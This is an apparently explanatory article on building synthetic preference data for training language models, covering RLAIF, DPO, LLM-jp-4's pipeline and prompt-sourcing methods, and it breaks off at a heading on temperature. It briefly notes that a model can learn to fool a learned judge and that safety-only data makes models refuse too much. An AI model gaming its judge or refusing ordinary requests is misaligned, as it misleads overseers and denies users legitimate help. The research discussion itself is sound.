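# Eight design choices in building synthetic preference data for language models

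## What a synthetic preference pipeline does

Synthetic preference data records which of two or more answers to a question is better. A language model generates the answers, judges them, and sometimes writes the question too. Developers use this data late in an assistant's training, to improve the answers of a model that already writes fluently. The pipeline that produces the data collects questions, generates answers, judges them, and turns the judgements into training examples.

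A prompt is the text that someone gives a model, and a response is what the model writes back. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over all the responses it could write to a given prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, taken before preference training begins, and training should not move the policy too far from it. The judge is the language model, trained scoring model, written rule or program used to decide which response is better. Its verdict produces a preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

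### Why train on preferences at all

A model usually goes through two stages before preference training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good responses that people or stronger models wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes SFT as giving a model form and preference tuning as giving it taste.

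An SFT example raises the probability of one good response but carries no information about which of the model's other likely responses are bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers, which is roughly what faithful imitation of human text would produce. They also point out that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

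Something similar seems to hold for models. A model has what *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls a generation-verification gap if, when it generates several responses and picks one by its own judgement, the pick is better than its average single response. In creative-writing tests on two small Qwen3 models, the gap widened as the number of responses grew, and the 8-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the 4-billion-parameter one at every number of responses. Because of this gap, even the model that made the judgements can learn from them.

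When a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests, developers often skip preference training and go straight to reinforcement learning against the checker, according to *What Broke & Why*. This avoids relying on a learned judge, which a model can learn to fool. Preference data is worthwhile for tasks with no such checker, like writing a useful summary or declining a dangerous request without being evasive.

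### From human labels to model labels

The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically needed tens of thousands of human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of these with AI feedback and called the approach RLAIF. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of responses for harmlessness against a list of about ten written principles, while the labels for helpfulness still came from humans. The paper did not test AI labels directly against human ones, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, did. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels to the SFT model 73% of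 the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, against 76% with human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, dates the main shift to AI feedback to the arrival of models as strong as GPT-4, since earlier ones were too unreliable to supervise anything, and says RLAIF eventually became the default.

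Teams adopted model-generated preferences largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and one from a model costs less than a cent. Lee and colleagues estimate their own saving at more than tenfold. Model labels also arrive quickly, so a team can relabel all its data if it changes its mind about what it wants.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with an AI's. How any bias in the AI's preferences carries through to the trained model is an open question. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but more bias. If that is right, collecting more data helps more when the labels are human, because random errors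 average out over a hundred thousand pairs, while an AI judge's consistent bias toward long answers, for example, does not. Lambert says that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody has worked out the best mix of human and synthetic data across all domains.

### Turning verdicts into a training signal

A verdict that one response beats another is not yet a quantity that a training algorithm can optimize. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward, and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference between the two rewards:

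$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to that prompt, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, as do rewards of 7 and 6.

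The older way of using preference labels has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

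$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

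Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The trouble is $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one and requires a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward term cancels, since it depends only on the prompt and is the same for both responses. This leaves a loss that involves nothing except the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

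$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)\big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w | x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w | x)}$$

The quantity $\Delta_w$ measures how much the policy has raised or lowered the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ measures the same for the rejected response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs in the dataset, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the weights that training adjusts.

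One pair is enough to see it work. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the two models give the responses these natural-log probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Policy minus reference | Times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20.0 | −19.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Rejected | −18.0 | −18.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The difference between the two entries in the last column is 0.6. Since $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.646$, the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.646 \approx 0.44$. The policy has learned something from this pair, because the loss has fallen from $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical and the difference was zero.

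The policy still gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one, −18.4 against −19.2, because DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, which strongly favored the rejected response. The chosen response also doesn't have to become more likely. If its log-probability had fallen to −21.0 and the rejected response's to −20.2, the difference would again be 0.6 and the loss would be the same.

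Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's current ordering is. In the example, the weight is $1 - 0.646 = 0.354$, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore gradually stop affecting training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

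### Reward model or direct training

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) treats both methods as ways of making preferred responses more likely relative to dispreferred ones, and asks why anyone would need more than the direct method, DPO. The question is fair, because the reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO would use, so training one adds no new human or AI judgements.

A separate reward model can be reused. Sarr (2025) notes in *The Architecture of Synthetic Alignment* that developers can inspect what it has learned, combine it with other signals such as a safety score, and have it score unlabelled responses. But developers must get two training stages to work, with several models in memory and the policy generating text throughout. The reward model also becomes outdated, because it was trained on responses from the initial policy and the later policy writes different ones.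 Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a language model score each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model or stored labels. Evaluators preferred the result to the SFT model 74% of the time on summarization, but the method required calling the judge throughout training.

DPO trains in one stage on a fixed file of pairs, so it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But it accepts only pairs, so it treats a pair scored 9 and 2 the same as a pair scored 7 and 6 unless someone filters them beforehand. Much of the work in a DPO pipeline therefore goes into deciding which pairs to keep.

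### A small pipeline from end to end

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a family of open Japanese language models. It describes one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 32 billion that uses only about 4 billion of them for any one token. Both went through SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

The team took most of its prompts at random from the data it had used for SFT and added one set of safety-related instructions. The SFT model wrote four responses to each prompt. Sampling used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each token to the smallest set of most likely options that together hold 95% of the probability. Each of the two models generated its own responses, so each had its own dataset.

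The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then rated the responses. For ordinary prompts, its instructions listed usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity as criteria. It had to write a short justification and then give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, marking down repetition but not penalizing brief reasoning. For safety prompts it used a scale from 1 to 5, and any response that contained a violation was to get a 1 or 2, however good the rest was. The team chose this judge partly for legal reasons, having ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models because their terms restrict, or might restrict, what others can do with the outputs.

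The team used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, subject to filters. For ordinary prompts, the top score had to be above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the bottom score. A prompt whose four responses score 9, 7, 7 and 4 therefore yields a pair, with the 9 chosen and the 4 rejected. Scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7 yield no pair because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 yield none because the top score is too low. The team also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to write longer answers.

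As a side effect, these rules remove prompts that the model always handles well or always handles badly, leaving only those where it sometimes succeeds. That may explain why one set of mathematics prompts gave the 8-billion-parameter model 5,000 pairs at its low reasoning setting but only 874 at the high one. Four carefully reasoned solutions may tend to be all right or all wrong, leaving no difference in quality for the judge to find. A cap on total length may also have removed some of the longer solutions.

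The final datasets held 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Each SFT model served as its own reference model, with $\beta = 0.5$ as in the worked example, and training made two passes over the data. On the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a model judge grades out of 10, the larger model scored 7.82, against 7.33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two were level in English. These results don't isolate the effect of the preference stage, because Liu and colleagues compare only finished models. gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the reasoning and answers that the models imitated during SFT, so they were exposed to any leanings it has in both stages.

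### Eight choices, or three stages

Each step above was a decision that could have been made differently. Sarr groups such decisions into eight design choices. The table lists the options for each, with the choice made for LLM-jp-4 in the last column.

| Choice | Options | What it trades off | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Existing sets; instruction inversion (start from a text and generate the prompt it would answer); self-prompting (a model writes new prompts) | Known, controlled coverage against variety | Existing SFT prompts, plus a safety set |
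| Response sampling | Ordinary sampling; best-of-N (draw N, keep the one the judge scores highest); several models | Generation cost against better or more varied candidates | Four samples, best against worst |
| Division of roles | One model for everything; separate models for writing, judging and refining | Simplicity against the skill a specialist can reach | Policy writes, another model judges |
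| Refinement and filtering | Leave responses alone; critique and revise; tree search over revisions; filter by rule or score | Computing time against pair quality | No rewriting; score and length filters |
| Judge | Written principles; an outside model; the policy itself; a mix with human labels | Scale and independence against inherited or self-reinforcing bias | Outside model |
| Form of the feedback | Binary verdict; scalar score; critiques or scores on several criteria | Ease of use against information kept | Score from 1 to 10, reduced to pairs |
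| When to generate | Once before training; in rounds; continuously | Cost against how well the data fits the changing policy | Once |
| Evaluation | Human raters; a model judge; automatic metrics; checks for lost abilities | Reliability against price and speed | Automatic benchmarks and a model judge |

This is one author's scheme, from the second of four articles on the subject, and the field has not settled on it. Sarr thinks these choices often matter more than the choice between a reward model and direct training. They are not fully separate, since a team that gives one model every role has also picked its judge. Under timing, Sarr contrasts "on-policy" data with "offline" data, but the two terms describe different things. The policy itself writes on-policy responses, and other models write off-policy ones. Offline data is generated once, before training, while online data is generated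 afresh as the policy changes. LLM-jp-4's data is offline and, at least at first, on-policy. As training changes the policy, the stored responses resemble its output less and less.

Song (2026) divides the same work into three stages in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey from the Korean university KAIST. Response synthesis produces the candidates, preference evaluation judges them, and preference instantiation turns the judgements into a form that a training algorithm can use. Song represents a dataset as a collection of triples, each containing a prompt $x$ drawn from some distribution of tasks, a set of responses $\mathbf{y}$ from a synthesis strategy, and signals $\mathbf{s}$ from an evaluator. Instantiation then converts those signals into separate scores, pairs, or rankings of a whole group. In LLM-jp-4, instantiation is the step from four ratings to one pair, which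 no single item in Sarr's list covers.

Song's version takes the prompts as given and leaves out testing the finished model, both of which Sarr counts among the eight choices. But it shows clearly how the stages depend on each other. If all the candidates for a prompt are nearly alike, even a perfect judge will find little difference between them. If the judge gives one verdict on a whole response, no later step can recover which sentence was wrong. Training on pairs can also narrow the range of responses that the policy writes, which leaves less contrast in the next batch when a team repeats the process. A choice that looks good alone may therefore do little if earlier steps don't produce the data it needs.

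Experiments that compare these choices rely heavily on three benchmarks:

- AlpacaEval 2 has a GPT-4 model compare answers to open-ended instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the tested model wins.
- Arena-Hard also uses a model as judge, on more complex prompts.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words.

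## Getting the prompts: existing sets, instruction inversion and self-prompting

Prompts limit what every later step in the pipeline can do. If a set contains no questions about tax, no judge will compare two answers about tax, and the policy will improve on tax only if training on other subjects carries over. LLM-jp-4's preference data mostly reuses the prompts from its supervised stage. A team can also take an existing text and generate the prompt it would answer (instruction inversion), or have a model write new prompts (self-prompting).

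### Existing sets and taxonomies

The biggest ready-made sets are logs of people using chatbots. They are as realistic as prompts get, but messy. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 250,000 prompts in WildChat, a public collection of such logs. Around 70,000 of them were versions of one request, for help writing instructions for the image generator Midjourney. Removing those and everything not in English left 190,000 prompts, some of which were still nonsense or contained no clear question.

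Prompts written to order cost far more. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) estimates that crowd workers for one Anthropic dataset cost at least $60,000. The dataset contains about 40,000 attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, which works out to at least roughly $1.50 per attempt.

Logs also raise a privacy problem, because users tell chatbots about their health and other private matters. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) learn people's preferences from private data while mathematically limiting how much any one record can affect the result. They then use those preferences to rank responses to public prompts. The public prompts differ from the private ones, but the preferences carried over well enough to be useful in training.

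None of this guarantees coverage, so teams use a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of request the policy should handle, and collect prompts under each heading. Sarr mentions UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with prompts picked to target instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Teams can also use a taxonomy to audit an existing set by having a model label each prompt by topic and purpose and then looking for headings with few prompts, though this won't reveal gaps in kinds of request the taxonomy omits. Yu and colleagues tested an automatic version that drops a prompt if its tags are already in the selection, and it improved the trained model only marginally.

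### Turning existing text into prompts

Much of the web, such as repair guides and recipes, consists of answers to questions nobody wrote down. Instruction inversion generates those questions. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea from machine translation, where a model translates good sentences back into the source language to make extra training pairs.

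"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and answer, and trained a LLaMA model on them to predict the instruction from the answer. It then cut web pages into self-contained segments, each the text under one heading, and used this model to write an instruction for each of 502,000 segments. A second copy of LLaMA, trained on the same 3,200 pairs to predict the answer from the instruction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale. The paper then trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate all the new pairs again, and trained once more.

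Only 41,821 pairs, about 8%, passed the strictest filter. Instruction-following kept improving as the team trained on more of these top-rated pairs, but training on unfiltered pairs didn't improve it, no matter how many were used. The 65-billion-parameter version beat an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in 84% of comparisons. A LLaMA model of the same size, trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the dataset that supplied the 3,200 examples, did so in 72%.

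Instruction inversion produces SFT data. A preference pipeline still needs to pair each web-text answer with a worse response, or it can discard the text and keep only the prompt.

Shi and colleagues used inversion to build preference pairs directly, with the real text as the rejected response. Each pair in their safety data needed a dangerous request, a good refusal and a bad answer. Models like GPT-4 tend to refuse to write the request or the bad answer, but people have already posted plenty of harmful text.

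The team trained LLaMA to write the prompt for a given response, using ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Then they gave it hate speech from an annotated corpus, self-harm posts from Reddit and Twitter, sexual stories from Reddit, and tips from two Reddit forums for illegal and unethical advice. For each text, the model wrote a prompt that might have produced it. The team kept only the prompts that GPT-4 classed as unsafe to answer. For the chosen response, they tried both an answer that GPT-4 wrote and then approved, and a fixed one-line apology.

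The 22,217 texts produced 10,254 pairs. The yield was 65% for hate speech but 28% for self-harm, perhaps because many self-harm posts describe the writer's own distress, and the natural prompt for such a post may be harmless. One author checked 200 pairs and found every part valid in 96% of them.

Shi and colleagues then trained Alpaca, a small instruction-following model based on LLaMA, on 4,500 of these pairs and 4,500 ordinary ones, since safety data alone makes a model refuse too much. In the ordinary pairs, the rejected response was a refusal taken at random from the safety set, so the model also saw cases where refusing was wrong. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged safe on 300 prompts from each of three sources. The last column gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which measures general helpfulness.

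| Model | Anthropic prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 4.43 |
| Alpaca + Anthropic's human-labelled pairs | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 3.03 |
| Beaver (Alpaca + BeaverTails' human-labelled data) | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 4.55 |
| Alpaca + Safer-Instruct, GPT-4 answers | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 4.78 |
| Alpaca + Safer-Instruct, fixed apology | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 4.63 |
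| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 | 8.99 |

Averaged over all three sources, the Safer-Instruct models beat Beaver by a wide margin, but most of that margin comes from the third column, where the test prompts came from the same process as their training data. On the other two sources they are about level with Beaver, which is still a good result for data with no human labels. The other models' low scores in the third column also suggest that inverted prompts are hard in a way the older sets are not. GPT-4 answered 40% of them unsafely, although it had classed prompts of this kind as unsafe to answer. The fixed apology produced the safest model, but that reply doesn't help a user in trouble.

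### Having a model write the prompts

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, grows a small set of prompts into a large one. In their version, Yu and colleagues showed the model eight prompts drawn at random from the pool and had it write a similar one. They discarded the new prompt if its wording was too close to that of any existing prompt, or if it mentioned something a text-only model can't handle, such as an image. The drawback is that new prompts often stay close to the examples.

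*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no example prompts. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show whose turn it is. Magpie sends the model the marker that opens the user's turn and nothing after it. Because the model was trained to continue text in this format, it writes something a user might plausibly say. The pipeline stops it at the end of the turn, then feeds the message back as a normal prompt to get a response. Repeating this millions of times gives millions of different prompts. To steer the subject, the team can add a system prompt that describes the assistant as, for example, a mathematics tutor.

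Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on several datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 7.2% with Self-Instruct data, 14.6% with WildChat and 22.0% with Magpie. The WildChat comparison is weak evidence about prompts, because its responses came from different models. The Self-Instruct comparison is better controlled, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced both sets, though the Magpie set was three times as large. To create preference data, the team sampled five responses to each of 100,000 Magpie prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. DPO on those pairs raised the win rate to 45.5%.

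### SynPO

In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write prompts. Their method, SynPO, starts from 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They took two random keywords from each prompt, added one from an unrelated prompt, and trained the model to write the original prompt and its answer from the three words. To get new prompts, they drew each set of three keywords from a single paragraph of web text, so the words in a set were related but the subjects varied across sets.

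Including an irrelevant keyword in training raised GPT-4 Turbo's quality rating of the generated prompts from 7.9 to 9.0 out of 10, with no loss of variety. A model trained only on relevant keywords presumably uses all of them, even when the result is awkward. Using ten keywords instead of three lowered quality to 7.1.

SynPO gets the chosen responses for its new prompts from a model it calls a response improver. In each of four rounds, the current policy answers the 18,000 seed prompts, and SynPO trains a fresh copy of the initial model to rewrite those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This improver then rewrites the policy's answers to new prompts. The improved answer becomes the chosen response, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one. SynPO uses a scoring model to filter out pairs with little difference between them, and adds 10,000 of the remaining pairs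 to a pool that grows each round. It then trains the initial model again on the whole pool with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response.

Over the four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B. On Arena-Hard, both models peaked in the third round and then fell by about a point. Scores on grade-school maths rose from 51.9% to 55.7% for Llama but fell from 34.7% to 31.1% for Mistral. Dong and colleagues attribute Mistral's fall in maths to the much smaller scoring model that filtered its pairs.

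Sarr reports that most of SynPO's improvement comes from the diversity of its prompts, and presents this as a quotation from Dong and colleagues. The sentence does not appear in their published paper, and their experiments point the other way. In one test they trained Llama 3 for a single round on 20,000 prompts from different sources, building the pairs in two ways. One used the response improver. The other sampled five responses and had a scoring model pick the best and worst. These are the length-controlled win rates:

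| Source of prompts | Pairs from the response improver | Pairs from sampling and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 23.8 | 7.8 |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7 | 9.1 |
| SynPO | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| SynPO and UltraFeedback mixed | 23.4 | 14.2 |

Changing how the pairs are built moves the result by 15 points with SynPO's prompts, while changing the prompts moves it by at most 2.6 points with the improver. Pair building also matters in the full four-round comparison, where every iterative method used the same self-generated prompts. Llama 3 reached 14.2% with sampling and ranking, 24.8% when it judged its own responses, and 32.1% with the improver.

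Much of SynPO's gain doesn't require new prompts. Training Llama 3 on the seed data alone, first by SFT and then on preference pairs, raised its score to 24.6%, which accounts for 19 of the 27 points SynPO gained. The remaining 8 or so points come from the new prompts, the repeated rounds and the larger dataset combined. The seed answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the "self-boosting" is partly imitation of a stronger model.

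Prompt variety may still matter a great deal, because the experiment tested only fairly varied sets. The mixed set also did clearly better with sampling and ranking, so good prompts may matter more when the responses are weak.

### One paragraph, two prompts

Suppose a baking forum contains this post: "A starter that smells of nail polish remover is underfed. Pour off all but a spoonful, feed it flour and water twice a day, and keep it somewhere warm. Mine came back after four days."

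An inversion model takes the whole post as input and might generate this prompt: "My sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover. Is it dead, or can I save it?" The post answers that question well, so the team gets both a prompt and a response. But the response keeps any flaws in the post. In this case the writer mentions their own starter, so an assistant that imitated the post would falsely claim to own one.

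A keyword generator works from much less. Given "starter", "flour" and "smell", it might write, "Does the type of flour affect how a sourdough starter smells?" The question is sensible, but the post doesn't answer it, and the pipeline still has to produce both responses. The generator might equally interpret "starter" as a first course and write about dinner parties. The same keywords can produce many different prompts, which adds variety, but nothing ensures that any of them reflects something a person wanted to know.

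### Comparing the sources

| | Existing sets | Instruction inversion | Self-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real requests, including real nonsense | Real subject matter in a model's wording | Plausible, but only a model's idea of a user |
| Coverage | Whatever past users asked | Whatever texts the team can find | Broad, with a lean toward common requests |
| Cost | Free if public, expensive to commission | Cheap to generate, but filtering discards many | Cheapest |
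| Duplication | Popular templates | Low if the texts differ | Tends to grow with the set |
| Inherited habits | Those of the users | Those of the reversed model's training prompts | Those of the generator |

Cost is rarely a reason to avoid generated prompts. Xu and colleagues made three million prompts and responses with the smaller of their two models for about 12 cents per thousand. Writing the prompts took 3% of the computing time, and writing the responses took the rest.

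A bigger worry is that the prompts reflect the generator's habits. More than half of the prompts from the larger Magpie model were requests for information, and few called for reasoning. A model trained on them scored 48% on grade-school maths, against 72% for Meta's own Llama 3 chat model. Adding 150,000 prompts aimed at maths, code and reasoning raised the score to 63%. A standard benchmark made this weakness easy to find, but a gap in an area without a benchmark could go unnoticed. Inversion only partly avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues expect their prompts to lean toward the kinds of request common in ShareGPT.

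### Finding the prompt that a failed response satisfies

Inversion can also start from a policy's own mistakes. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a Chinese answer in exactly two bullet points. The model writes a good answer with three. An ordinary pipeline marks that response as rejected and pairs it with a corrected version. But the response would have been right for a user who wanted three bullet points. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so lowering the probability of the three-bullet answer here can also lower it for prompts where it is correct.

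Their remedy is to use the failed response twice. They took 2,000 prompts with constraints that a program can check and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write three responses to each. Of the 6,000 responses, 3,420 met some constraints but not all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote hints on how to fix the failures, and the Qwen model then corrected its responses. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the corrected response as the chosen one.

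When the failed response was coherent, complete and true, Gemini also wrote an "achieved prompt" that the response did satisfy. This prompt had to ask for what the response actually did, such as three bullet points, rather than just drop the broken constraint. Gemini checked the 316 achieved prompts and passed 282. Each of these gave a second pair with the same two responses and the labels swapped. The team then ran standard DPO on all 1,725 pairs.

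They tested what the policy had learned on 146 held-out cases by comparing the rewards implied by DPO, which measure how far training raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference model. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the policy ranked the two responses correctly 99% of the time under the original prompt but only 6.8% of the time under the achieved prompt, because training had lowered the failed response's probability almost regardless of the prompt. Adding the reversed pairs raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%. The average margin under the achieved prompt was barely above zero, so the policy had mostly stopped making the error but had not learned a strong preference the other way.

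The control experiments give convincing evidence of why this happened. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs left the figure at 6.8%, so the extra data alone had no effect. Reversed pairs whose prompts came from mechanically editing the broken constraints raised it to only 32.9%. The full method gave 61.6% on a second set of cases built with a different model, Kimi K2.6. Human annotators who saw only the achieved prompt and the two responses agreed with the swapped label in 99% of 200 cases.

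The benchmark gains are smaller. On the third turn of Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns in eight languages, the untrained model scored 69.5. Training on ordinary pairs lowered this to 66.1, and the full method raised it to 70.5. On IFEval, the full method scored about three points higher than ordinary training in the main run, but only one point higher on average across three runs. On IFBench, another test with checkable constraints, ordinary training lengthened the average response from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, while the full method lengthened it to only 2,565. Raising the number of reversed pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number of ordinary pairs brought the IFBench score below the untrained model's. The main results all come from one small model, and the method depends on constraints clear enough for someone to say exactly what a response got right.

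### Choosing which prompts to keep

A team usually has more prompts than it needs. Yu and colleagues got better results by choosing prompts based on the responses to them than by having a strong model rate each prompt. They reasoned that a vague or contradictory prompt doesn't make clear what response is wanted, so some of the responses to it are very bad.

RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) samples many responses to each prompt, 64 in the main experiment. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses. RIP then drops the prompt if the worst response scores too low or is too short, or if the gap in reward between the best and worst is too wide. RIP's developers set the cutoffs by trying several and comparing the trained models.

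DPO on filtered WildChat prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 57.8%. The filter accounts for 9.4 points of this gain, and DPO on unfiltered prompts would have produced the rest. On Arena-Hard, the filter added 8.7 points. Six other filters made little difference, including one that used Llama 3.1 405B to rate each prompt's usefulness.

The surviving prompts also make good examples for Self-Instruct. Yu and colleagues had the model write 20,000 new prompts from them and filtered those in the same way. A model trained on the result scored 60.2% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than one trained on the filtered human prompts, but slightly lower on Arena-Hard and on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests.

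RIP's preference for small gaps is compatible with LLM-jp-4's rule, which required a gap of at least two points, because the two rules deal with different faults. A tiny gap means the judge saw almost no difference in quality, while a huge one suggests a problem with the prompt. An upper limit on the gap also matters more for RIP, because the worst of 64 responses is likely to be much worse than the worst of four. AIR, a later set of controlled experiments on preference data, also favours prompts whose responses vary little in score.

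A hard maths problem can look like a vague prompt by these measures, because some solutions are right and others badly wrong. RIP may therefore remove difficult prompts that are clear, though this might not be a loss. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues) found that models learn preference examples in a consistent order across training runs, and that examples too difficult for a model's capacity make the result worse. Two of the filters that RIP beat kept the examples that were hardest for the model. When a program can check the responses, a simpler way to filter by difficulty is to keep the prompts that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

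Removing near-duplicates is more routine. The Self-Instruct filter uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two prompts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both prompts. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the ocean" share five words in order out of 13 in total, so they score 10/13, or 0.77. That is above the usual limit of 0.7, so the filter removes the second prompt. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only one word with the first prompt and scores 0.17, so the filter keeps it, though it is nearly the same request. To catch such cases, Xu and colleagues turn each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and measure the distance to its nearest neighbour.

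Several signs of a poor prompt set are visible before training, or soon after it:

- One template makes up a large share of the set, as the Midjourney requests did in WildChat.
- The duplicate filter discards a growing share of new prompts, which means the generator has little new to add.
- Far fewer prompts survive filtering in one category than in the others, as with self-harm in Safer-Instruct.
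- Many prompts draw short, low-scoring responses alongside good ones.
- The trained model gets worse at a skill that few of the prompts exercise, as happened with Magpie and maths.
- Prompts overlap with the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Dong and colleagues searched for shared 13-word sequences and found them in one of AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions and four of Arena-Hard's 500, too few to affect their results much.

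## Sampling several responses and choosing which pair to keep

Teams usually sample several responses to each prompt and keep two as a preference pair. LLM-jp-4 used four responses per prompt, while RIP, the prompt filter described above, used 64. Larger samples contain better responses, but the gain shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and the best and worst responses in a large sample can make a poor training pair.

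### Temperature

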